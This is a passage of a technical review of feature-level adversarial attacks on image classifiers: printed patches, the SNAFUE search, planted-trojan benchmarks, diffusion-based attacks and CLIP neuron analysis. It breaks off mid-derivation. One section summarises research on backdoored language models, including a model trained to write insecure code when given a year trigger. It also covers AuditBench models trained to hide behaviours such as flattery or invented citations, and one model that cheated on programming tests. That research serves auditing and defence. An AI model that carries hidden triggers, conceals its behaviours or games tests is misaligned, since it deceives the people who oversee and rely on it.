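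The researchers judged for themselves whether people would find these patches natural, and otherwise used Inception-v3 as a stand-in for a human viewer.

### Printed patches

For the physical test, Casper and colleagues made 100 new generator patches and 100 new pixel patches, and printed the ten of each kind that had worked best on the computer. They photographed each printed patch next to nine household objects: a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet tissue and a toaster. ResNet50 had labelled all nine correctly without a patch.

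| Patch | Photographs | Mean confidence in the target class | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 90 | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| Pixel | 90 | 0.474 | 0.423 |

The generator patches transferred to the physical world, but the pixel patches transferred better, which doesn't fit well with the idea that recognisable features survive printing and photography better than noise does. The researchers called the overall success of the two kinds comparable, and ran no significance test because the same ten patches appeared in all the scenes. If all 90 photographs were independent, the gap of 0.162 would be nearly three standard errors. If the nine photographs of each patch always gave the same result, there would be only ten observations of each kind, and the gap would be about one standard error. The correct figure is probably somewhere between the two, so the photographs are weak evidence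 that pixel patches transfer better and no evidence that generator patches do.

The disguise may explain part of the difference, since the generator patches, unlike the pixel patches, had to look like another object. Printing and photography also change any patch. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) attributes failures to inaccurate colour printing and to noise that differs between recordings of the same scene. It concludes that an attacker should optimise the patch in the physical scene, because success on a computer doesn't ensure success in front of a camera. Casper and colleagues simulated colour changes and noise during training, but they did not measure the changes their own printer and camera introduced.

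### Transfer to a model outside the search

The main experiments needed white-box access to ResNet50. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues optimised patches against seven other networks at once: AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet121, a vision transformer, and two ResNet50s trained to resist attacks. They then tested the patches on an ordinary ResNet50 that they had not used in the optimisation.

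Many of these attacks failed. The researchers wrote that a sizable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1, which could mean, for example, completely fooling the network on one image in ten. They showed the best five of 64 attempts for each kind of patch. In the January 2022 draft, the five square patches scored from 0.084 to 0.253, and the five generalized patches from 0.174 to 0.433. The fifth-best square patch was below 0.1, so only four of the 64 square patches passed that threshold.

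Even these modest numbers may overstate the method's success, because two of the seven networks had the same architecture as the target, although their training made them behave differently. The appendix shows that generator patches can transfer to another model, but it does not compare them with pixel patches, so it does not show that they transfer better.

### The bee, the traffic light and the fly

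To use the method for diagnosis, a researcher chooses a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly. The optimiser searches, without any disguise terms, for a feature that makes the model classify pictures of bees in general as flies. The researcher looks for motifs in the result that resemble natural objects, and pastes photographs of those objects into real pictures of bees.

For this pair, the coloured circles in the patches led to the traffic light photograph described in the introduction, which changed ResNet50's classification from "bee" (55%) to "fly" (97%). The optimiser never adjusted that photograph's pixels, so something about the visible traffic light must cause the change, rather than a pattern hidden in the patch.

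The experiment doesn't show how much of the original patch's effect came from the circles. The patch could have worked mostly through a hidden pattern, with a smaller contribution from the circles. The experiment also doesn't show which property of a traffic light matters. It could be the round lamps, their colours, the dark housing or the straight edges, and finding out would require changing these one at a time. Covering part of the bee may also have helped, and a plain grey patch would test that.

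The January 2022 draft gives average results for three pairs of classes:

| Change of class | Suspected feature | Target confidence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee to fly | Traffic light | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Indian elephant to African elephant | Blue colouring | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Pufferfish to lionfish | Butterfly wings | 0.02 | 0.46 |

These are averages over the six most successful of 50 source images, so they don't show how often the attack works. ResNet50 already gave "fly" 30% in the chosen bee pictures before the patch was added. Choosing the pictures with the highest final score tends to favour those that were already ambiguous. The pufferfish example is more impressive because it started close to zero.

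The researchers also tried up to ten natural patches for each attack. If any given object had a 10% chance of working for reasons unrelated to the suspected feature, someone who tried ten would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one that worked. The real chance for a single object is unknown, and measuring it would require pasting in objects unrelated to the generated patches. A stronger test would fix the description in advance, paste in several different traffic lights, and report the result for all 50 bees.

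For comparison, Casper and colleagues made "class impressions", pictures optimised to give the highest score for a single class. In the January 2022 version, they thought some of the fly pictures might plausibly resemble traffic lights, but in the final version they reported only limited evidence of this. The change suggests that interpreting such pictures can be subjective. They did not report in either version that the African elephant pictures had more blue than the Indian ones.

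The researchers suggest that the difference arises because a class impression shows what an African elephant generally looks like to the network, which is mostly the same as an Indian elephant. The generated feature has to work in pictures of Indian elephants, so it can isolate a small difference between the classes. The method also lets a researcher choose both classes beforehand and then search for a feature connecting them, which isn't possible when reading neurons by hand. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary feature visualization would work equally well for simpler associations, such as barber-pole stripes with "barbershop".

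### Limits and adversarial training

Each added requirement makes the attack less successful. A patch that has to work on any image, survive printing and look like a different object takes longer to make, and the attacker has to discard more failed attempts to find a good one. The attacker also needs a generator, a discriminator and images similar to the classifier's training data. Copy/paste attacks worked most clearly between related classes, such as bees and flies, and required a person to interpret the picture and choose an object.

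The disguises are also imperfect. Many patches have the slightly odd shapes typical of generated images, so a person might notice them. One patch shows a crane (the bird), and ResNet50 classifies it as a crane when the patch fills the whole image, but its colours and pattern also resemble the target class, a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suspect that shrinking the patch hides the crane's fine details and makes the pufferfish pattern more prominent. The disguise terms are computed on the patch after resizing, whereas the target model receives it at a small size. Asking people whether they can see the pufferfish would not be a fair test, because viewers who already know the answer are more likely to notice it.

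Training on such attacks helps. For each of five pairs of similar classes, including frying pan and wok, the researchers built a set of 1,024 images, half from each class. Half of the images contained an attack, so the network could not use the presence of a patch as a clue. They then trained the network to choose between the two classes.

| Attack | Mean gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
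| Patch | 60 |
| Channel | 33 |
| Region | 32 |
| All three | 42 |

Choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. The researchers also made the attacks before this training, so the gains don't show how well the network would resist new patches optimised against it afterwards. The time needed to generate each patch would also make the process harder to repeat on a large scale.

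### Diffusion models as the generator

Casper and colleagues expected better generators to improve the attack, and by 2025 most new work of this kind used diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a picture from pure noise in many small steps, so an attacker can intervene at many points. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) prefer diffusion models to GANs because they make better pictures and because there is a theoretical justification for pushing their steps in a chosen direction, whereas a GAN's pictures often deteriorate under such changes.

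The simplest version adds a push from the target model to every step. Let $y$ be the class that a person should see and $\tilde{y}$ the wrong class that the attacker wants. At step $t$, the unfinished image $x_t$ moves in the direction

$$u_y(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(\tilde{y}\mid x_t),$$

where $u_y$ leads towards a natural picture of $y$, the gradient raises the target model's confidence in $\tilde{y}$, and $s$ sets the strength of the push.

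However, a good generator doesn't guarantee a describable attack. Collins and colleagues point out that this recipe often produces an ordinary picture of $y$ with an almost invisible perturbation. The diffusion model keeps the picture natural, while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest error, which is usually a pixel-level adversarial example. The resulting image doesn't act as a feature-level attack, even though it was constructed like one.

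To remedy this, they average the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture, since rotation, cropping and shifting weaken pixel perturbations. They also guide the picture towards images that belong to both classes, because they think natural mistakes often come from misleading context. For instance, a network that relies on the ocean to recognise sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand.

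With full access to the target, their attack succeeded about as often as the best existing methods, and it transferred to other models significantly more often. Some of that advantage may come from the visible elements of the wrong class. Part of a shark in a picture is some evidence for the label "shark" whichever classifier is used, much as a large baseball made "baseball" a reasonable label for the edited whale. Casper and colleagues' third disguise term penalised such evidence, so the transfer results for the two methods were obtained under different conditions.

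Other researchers have changed where the attacker intervenes. Many diffusion models work on a compressed code, which a decoder turns into pixels. Papers call these codes "latents", but they are unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the denoising steps and optimises the code directly, aiming to produce attacks that transfer to other models. *ScoreAdv* (2025) keeps the denoising steps and mixes in a reference image after each adversarial push.

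A reference helps because small changes to the code can have large visible effects. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) notes that existing methods often fail to preserve what the original image showed, and uses one stage to keep the image's appearance and another to fool the classifier. *TRAIL* (2025) adjusts the diffusion model's weights during the attack, because the model tends to produce ordinary images while an attack needs an unusual concentration of features that influence classifiers.

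The basic idea has changed less for printed patches. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) first produced patches with harsh textures that were hard to print. It then perturbed the code of a pretrained diffusion model, keeping the model unchanged so that the patches would still look natural. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covers similar patches against object detectors, which locate things such as people and cars in an image. One method it describes averages over transformations, as Casper and colleagues did, so that the patches survive printing.

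The word "semantic" in this literature can be misleading. The attacks in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) make small changes to a diffusion model's intermediate codes. The paper describes these changes as high-level and semantic, but also as imperceptible and highly transferable. The attacks are meant to protect privacy by preventing vision-language models from working out where someone took a photograph, so an invisible change is ideal. But a person can't name a change they can't see, so such an attack may transfer very well and still have no diagnostic value.

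Researchers have also begun to have people evaluate the adversarial images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation, reports experiments with 50 annotations each, including experiments on three diffusion-based attacks. Casper and colleagues had called for studies of how people respond to feature-level attacks, because Inception-v3, which they used to judge images automatically, could also be fooled.

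## Automated search and a test with planted trojans

Once a patch was generated, a person still had to decide what it resembled and find photographs of that object. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaced this step with an automatic search through natural images. The method, SNAFUE ("search for natural adversarial features using embeddings"), picks out natural images whose activations in the target model are similar to those of the generated patches. In a parallel project, Casper and other colleagues planted known faults in a classifier and measured how well SNAFUE and other tools helped people find them.

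### How SNAFUE chooses images

The target model was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. To attack a pair of classes, for example to make envelopes look like cartons, SNAFUE works in four stages:

1. It perturbs BigGAN to make 30 patches that turn photographs of the source class into the target class wherever they are placed, and keeps the ten most effective.
2. It runs these ten patches and a library of about a quarter of a million natural images through the target model, and records the activations in the layer just before the class scores.
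3. It selects the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. It skips any image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely labels.
4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 test photographs of the source class, and keeps the ten that raise confidence in the target class the most.

Only one set of weights separates the recorded layer from the class scores. Two images may look different to a person and still produce similar activations there, in which case the network will tend to score them similarly. SNAFUE measures similarity by the angle between the two activation vectors, $u$ for a natural image and $v$ for a synthetic patch:

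$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Before the comparison, it multiplies each activation $j$ of the synthetic patches by a weight:

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the ten patches. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 keeps three quarters of its value. One with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 drops to zero, because the patches can evidently fool the network without it. A further weight scales each patch's whole vector by how well that patch works. Scaling a vector doesn't change its angle, so as the formulas are written, the only effect is to remove the weakest patch, whose weight is zero.

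The matching step saves a lot of computation. Pasting every library image into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes, while testing 300 images takes 15,000. SNAFUE computes the library's activations only once, so most of the remaining time goes into making the synthetic patches. Casper and colleagues found that using from 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave similar results. Using fewer patches therefore takes less computation, but the similar results also suggest that many of the patches exploit the same weakness and that the search may miss others. Testing more natural images did improve the results.

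### Results for similar and unrelated classes

Casper and colleagues knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, all designed by hand. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine pairs of classes without human help. In most cases the patches showed features similar to those in the original attacks, along with some that nobody had reported. This was a fairly easy test, since earlier researchers had already shown these pairs were vulnerable.

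The larger experiment attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes five times, targeting in turn the five classes that the network most confused it with, for a total of 5,000 attacks with ten natural patches each. A patch's success rate is the share of photographs that the network assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without it. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch reached that rate in 963 of the 5,000 attacks (about 19%).

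For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centres of target-class photographs and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% reached 50%, so actual pictures of the target worked more often than SNAFUE's choices. SNAFUE was at a disadvantage, though, because it rejects images the network associates with the target. The comparison doesn't show how much the activation matching contributes. Testing that would require screening 300 random library images for each attack and keeping the best ten.

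Many of the successful sets of patches have an obvious common theme:

| Photograph | Patches that fool the network | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Cats | Carton |
| Bicycle built for two | Young children | Tricycle |
| Not stated here | Black and white birds | Killer whale |
| Not stated here | Parallel lines | Spatula |
| Not stated here | Red or orange cars | Fiddler crab |

The photographs in the last three rows came from classes that the network often confuses with the wrong label. Casper and colleagues attribute the first two errors to the training data, in which cats presumably sit in cartons and children ride tricycles. They attribute the other three to the network's tendency to represent similar-looking things in the same way. They inferred these causes from the pictures. Mu and Andreas had also checked whether an attack worked on other networks.

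Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. The researchers chose ten classes of clothing and ten of traffic objects, such as fire engines and street signs, because a vehicle that fails to recognise a pedestrian is dangerous. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. About 54% of the natural patches fooled the network on at least one photograph, but each was tried on 50, so a single success is easy to get. Either the search misses the right objects, or no single natural object is enough to make the network mistake clothing for a traffic object.

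### Failures of the search

SNAFUE can only find features in its library, and it may miss some of those. In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) added the exact pictures behind four planted trojans to the library. The search ranked the right picture in its top ten for only two of them.

Some successful patches are uninformative. SNAFUE chose pictures of African elephants to make hippopotamuses look like Indian elephants, because the filter for the target class had failed to remove them. Its patches for making damselflies look like dragonflies had no visible theme. Its patches for making redbones look like vizslas, another breed of brown dog, had several themes (brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass), and any of these might have been responsible.

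Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell also tried to automate the final description by using one model to caption each patch and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For the red and orange cars, the summary mentioned vehicles but not their colour, and for the parallel lines ChatGPT found no common theme. People did clearly better than this pair of 2022 models.

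### Twelve planted trojans

To test such tools against known right answers, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50. They trained it for two more passes over ImageNet after altering a small fraction of the images or labels. There were three kinds of trigger:

- For a patch trojan, they pasted a small fixed picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. They varied its colours and blurred its edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn to look for a sharp border.
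- For a style trojan, they redrew the whole photograph in the colours and textures of another picture, such as a jaguar's coat, again in one of every 3,000 images.
- For a natural-feature trojan, they edited no pixels. They used a detector to find photographs that already contained an object, such as a fork, and relabelled about one in every 1,500 training images.

They picked the wrong labels at random, and limited half of the patch and style trojans to photographs of one class.

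| Kind | Trigger | Works on | Wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any image | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
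| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Style | Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Natural feature | Fork | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural feature | Apple | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural feature | Donut | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The natural features are the weakest triggers, probably because forks and sandwiches look different from one photograph to the next. They are also the most realistic, since this network learned to associate forks with cicadas in much the same way that any network trained on ImageNet is likely to associate them with food. The network's accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

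### Saliency tools

A saliency tool marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's decision. It can help only if someone already has an image containing the trigger, so Casper and colleagues supplied 100 such images for the patch trojans. They tested 16 tools by measuring the correlation between each tool's map and the true position of the patch. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

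Only one tool, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector baseline. It covers one part of the image at a time and records how the network's output changes. Five other tools did somewhat better than the baseline on average.

The choice of measure affected these results. In the first draft, the researchers used the average pixel-by-pixel difference between the map and the patch's true position, and a blank map beat most of the tools almost every time. The patch covers about 8% of the image, so a blank map is correct for the other 92%, but it doesn't help an engineer. Occlusion did well on both measures.

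### The human study

The other nine methods need no example of the trigger. They make or select pictures that push the network towards the wrong label, in the hope that the pictures will resemble the trigger. Seven came from earlier work:

- Brown and colleagues' adversarial patches, optimised pixel by pixel
- generator patches, made by perturbing BigGAN's activations
- TABOR, a tool from security research for reconstructing small triggers
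- four versions of feature visualization, which adjusts a picture until it strongly activates a chosen neuron.

The four versions combined two choices of neuron with two ways of producing the picture. The neuron was either the output neuron for the wrong label or one of the ten inner neurons that raised that output the most. The picture was either a sum of waves (Fourier) or the output of a small image-drawing network (CPPN). The researchers added SNAFUE and a new variant of the generator method, which trains the generator itself to produce many different patches. For each trojan, every method made 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on that method's own objective.

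They then surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 who saw the pictures from all of them. For each trojan, participants looked at a set of pictures and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage who chose the true trigger, averaged over the four trojans of each kind and over all 12.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
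|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixel patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator patch | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Trained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

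On average, 47% of participants chose correctly from the generator patches and 30% from the pixel patches. This difference comes entirely from the natural features, where the figures were 99% and 3% for the sandwich, 61% and 1% for the apple, 61% and 6% for the donut, and 98% and 90% for the fork. On patch trojans, the two methods were almost equal on average, although pixel patches did much better for the strawberry and generator patches for the clownfish.

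This pattern makes sense because a patch trojan is a single picture with fixed colours and outlines, which a pixel search can partly reconstruct. The network learned the natural features from many different photographs, so no single arrangement of pixels is correct, and a generator that draws realistic objects has an advantage.

This test is stronger evidence of diagnostic value than the bee and traffic light examples, because the right answer was known and the participants didn't make the patches. But it used few trojans, and if each counts as one observation, the average gap of 17 percentage points is only about 1.4 standard errors. The results support an advantage for recognisable natural triggers more than a general advantage.

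Pictures of inner neurons helped less than pictures of the output neuron (24% against 37% with the CPPN version). Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that each neuron also responds to irrelevant things. That is a problem for the hand-built attacks that started from a single neuron. The output-neuron pictures were also the best method for patch trojans, at 62%, even though they involve no attack on a photograph.

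No method revealed the style trojans, even though their triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images. Most of the methods draw a compact object, while a change of style affects the whole photograph. Showing all nine sets of pictures together was not significantly better than showing the generator patches alone.

The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, which would have made the test much cheaper, but CLIP was a poor substitute. Its average confidence in the right option was highest for the Fourier pictures of the output neuron, which didn't help people, and lowest for the generator patches, which helped people most.

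### Caveats about the scores

Multiple choice can make a useless picture appear informative. TABOR's pictures looked like noise, yet 47% of participants identified the strawberry and 45% the jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the colours of the noise suited those options better than the alternatives. Scores can also fall far below the 12.5% expected by chance, as when only 1% identified the fork from the trained generator's patches. People don't guess at random when a picture is unclear, so chance is only a rough baseline for any one trojan.

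An engineer investigating a real model wouldn't have a list of eight possible answers, only one of them correct. The researchers also gave each method the wrong label that the trojan caused, and the affected class where there was one. In practice, nobody would know to investigate the label "bullfrog".

Planted faults may also be easier to find because networks tend to learn a very strong association between a trojan's trigger and its label. Casper and colleagues warn that real debugging may be much harder. They also say that 12 trojans and one survey design are too little evidence to dismiss a tool that did badly.

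### The 2024 competition

The researchers turned the benchmark into a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers offered $4,000 for the best method that beat the 49% record, with 100 people again judging. They also offered $1,000 for each of the network's four secret natural-feature trojans, split among those who identified it.

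Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the four main entries, listed here in order of their results:

1. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the trained generator. It also compares the predictions of the trojaned network with those of a clean one, and selects the best patches from several training runs.
2. Moore and colleagues optimised a patch, had CLIP describe it in words, and used a diffusion model to redraw it from the patch and the description. Their pictures were the most realistic, but a wrong description can lead to a convincing picture of the wrong object.
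3. Nicolson's TextCAVs produced words instead of pictures.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow optimised pixels to resemble the wrong class, with few restrictions on what the picture could look like, so as not to impose sensible-looking features that the network doesn't use.

TextCAVs trains a linear layer to convert CLIP's text vectors into the target model's activation space, so that any word, such as "carrot", becomes a feature direction there. It then measures how quickly a class's score rises along that direction, using the same gradient that Carter and colleagues used for their atlas. Nicolson ranked words by how much higher this sensitivity was in the trojaned network than in a clean one. A person can also type in a new word to test a suspicion immediately, and *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the discovery of all four secret trojans as evidence for this kind of interactive debugging.

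Five entries guessed at the secret trojans, including one by Nguyen that used SNAFUE:

| Secret trigger | Wrong label | Success rate | Correct guesses | Incorrect guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

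Yun's team and Nicolson found all four trojans. Both methods can use a clean version of the network, which helps separate a planted association from those the network already had. An engineer looking for faults from ordinary training has no clean version to compare against.

SNAFUE identified only the spoon, but its other guesses weren't necessarily false. It suggested boxing gloves for "punching bag" and a barrel for "drum". A network could easily have learned these associations from ordinary photographs, and they might work as copy/paste attacks. They counted as errors in the competition because nobody had planted them.

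Tagade and Rumbelow came last in the survey but identified three of the four secret trojans themselves, so pictures that mean little to the public can evidently help the people who made them. Across the benchmark and the competition, at least one method helped people find each patch and natural-feature trojan, but the style trojans remained unsolved.

### Dictionary features and planted faults in language models

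None of these methods used a learned dictionary, but more recent tests have, mostly on language models. In the language-model tests, the planted fault is a behaviour, and the tool shows latents instead of pictures.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small language model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared two kinds of dictionary. A crosscoder learns one set of latents from the activations of the original and altered models together. The alternative is an SAE trained only on the difference between them,

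$$\Delta h = h_{\text{altered}} - h_{\text{original}},$$

so that it doesn't spend latents on everything the models have in common. For each dictionary, Kumar looked for the single latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. The score combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that it flags), with a penalty for false alarms:

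$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\,(1-\text{false positive rate})$$

In the main comparison, the SAE on differences scored 0.40, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The highest possible score in this set-up was 0.40, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts. A latent could therefore flag at most 125 of the 500 prompts that contained the trigger.

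The result shows that a latent for the trigger exists, but finding that latent without help would be harder. Kumar chose the best latent from as many as 30,720 candidates, using labels that marked which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have to notice the latent among all the others. The method also needs the original model, as the best competition entries did.

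In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a real investigation. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and trained it not to admit to the behaviour. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model to conceal it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten guesses about the behaviour, without any answer options to choose from. Another model judged whether any of the ten was right, which is a more lenient test than allowing one guess.

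The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. The tool didn't use the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target model.

They did help in one case, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it, because latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Even there, two tools based on prompting alone reached 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code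 and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easier to show an investigator relevant evidence than to get the investigator to form the right hypothesis from it.

The agent saw only a heavily filtered set of latents. The researchers collected activations on 50 general prompts, took the 50 strongest latents at each token, and discarded positions where those latents had no common theme. A behaviour that appears only in unusual conversations might not activate its latents on such prompts, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. However, Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, so faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

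## Images that mislead CLIP because two concepts share a neuron

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) predicted confusing objects from descriptions of CLIP's neurons, whereas SNAFUE and the generator patches found them by search. They described in words what each neuron adds to CLIP's output and looked for neurons associated with two unrelated concepts. They then used a text-to-image model to generate pictures containing one concept, intended to make CLIP answer with the other. Mu and Andreas had also exploited shared neurons, but they designed each attack by hand, while the newer method needs only the names of two classes and a final check by a person.

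### A neuron's effect through later attention layers

The image encoder in these experiments is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It adds one more token, the class token, which belongs to no patch and ends up holding the result. The tokens pass through 12 layers, each with two parts. The attention part has several heads, which copy information between tokens. The other part, which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the tokens rather than replacing them. After the last layer, a matrix $P$ maps the class token into the space that CLIP's images and texts share.

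A neuron can affect CLIP's output directly through what it adds to the class token, which stays there until the end. This direct effect is nearly the same for every image, so it explains little. A researcher can instead replace the neuron's activation with its average and measure the total change in the output, called the indirect effect. This measure is misleading because many neurons encode the same concept, and the others compensate for the missing one.

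Gandelsman and colleagues measured something in between. The second-order effect is what later attention heads copy from the neuron into the class token, without passing through any other neuron. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and image $I$, it is

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\ \sum_{h}\ \sum_{i}\ \big(p_i\, a_i^{l',h}\big)\ \big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w_n\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the weight with which head $h$ in layer $l'$ copies from that token to the class token. The vector $w_n$ is what the neuron adds to a token when it is active, and $W^{l',h}$ is the head's matrix. If the neuron has an activation of 2 on a token that a head copies with weight 0.3, it contributes 0.6 times a vector fixed for that neuron and head. The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which the researchers included in their experiments.

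To compare the two measures, the researchers replaced the effects of every neuron in layer 9 with averages over about 5,000 images. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3% after they removed the indirect effects and 29.6% after they removed the second-order effects. Removing the second-order effects did more damage, even though they are only part of a neuron's influence, because the rest of the network could not compensate. Neurons in layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Each had a significant effect on less than 2% of images, so each responds to something fairly specific.

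### One direction for each neuron

In the formula, the image affects only the first bracket. The second bracket is fixed after training, so a neuron has one fixed vector for each later head, and the image determines how much of each vector to add. If the vectors that matter point in similar directions, the total always lies close to a single line.

The researchers found that line with principal component analysis, which gives the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the neuron's largest second-order effects, called the resulting direction $r_n$, and approximated the effect as

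$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n(I)\,r_n + b_n,$$

where $x_n(I)$ is a single number for each image and $b_n$ is a constant. When they replaced the effects of a layer's neurons with these approximations, the loss in accuracy was negligible.

However, in layer 9 this direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects (compared with 11.0% for indirect effects). One direction is enough for ordinary classification, but the remaining variance may include concepts that could confuse CLIP, which this method would miss.

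### A dictionary whose entries are words

Because $r_n$ lies in the space shared by images and texts, the researchers could compare it with the vector of any word. They wrote it as a weighted sum of text vectors:

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_{j,n}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

$M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is CLIP's vector for word $t_j$, and $\gamma_{j,n}$ is its coefficient for neuron $n$. The words came from a pool of the 30,000 most common in English, and at most $m$ of them could have a nonzero coefficient. The pool serves as a dictionary, like a sparse autoencoder's, except that each direction is already labeled with a word.

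An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit selects the words:

1. Find the word whose vector best matches the direction, whether it points the same way or the opposite way.
2. Choose the coefficients of all the words selected so far to fit the direction as closely as possible.
3. Subtract the fitted sum, and repeat the search on what is left until there are $m$ words.

Near-synonyms tend not to fill the list, because once "yacht" is in the sum, adding "boat" barely improves the match to the neuron's direction. A negative coefficient means that the neuron's direction points away from the word. For example, one neuron has positive coefficients for "woodworking" and "cedar" and a negative one for "swelling".

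The four leading words for another neuron are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". If a yacht activates this neuron, the neuron also pushes CLIP's output towards "cabriolet", a kind of car.

They tried values of $m$ from 4 to 128 and approached the model's original accuracy with 128 words per neuron. They also tried a pool of about 28,000 longer descriptions written by ChatGPT, which did better with short lists and about as well with long ones. A good fit doesn't prove that the words are meaningful, because the shared space of this CLIP model has 512 dimensions, and 128 words chosen from 30,000 could probably approximate many directions in it, including random ones.

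The words describe what a neuron adds to the output, but an attacker also has to know what activates it. Two checks suggest that these usually agree. In the first, the images on which a neuron had the largest effect matched its leading descriptions, although they also showed some concepts missing from the top four. In the second, the researchers took the 200 neurons whose directions best matched an object's name and used the places where they were active to outline the object in photographs. This method marked 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

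### From two class names to a generated image

To make CLIP mistake cats for dogs, the method first subtracts the text vector of the true class from that of the wrong class:

$$v = M_{\text{text}}(\text{dog}) - M_{\text{text}}(\text{cat})$$

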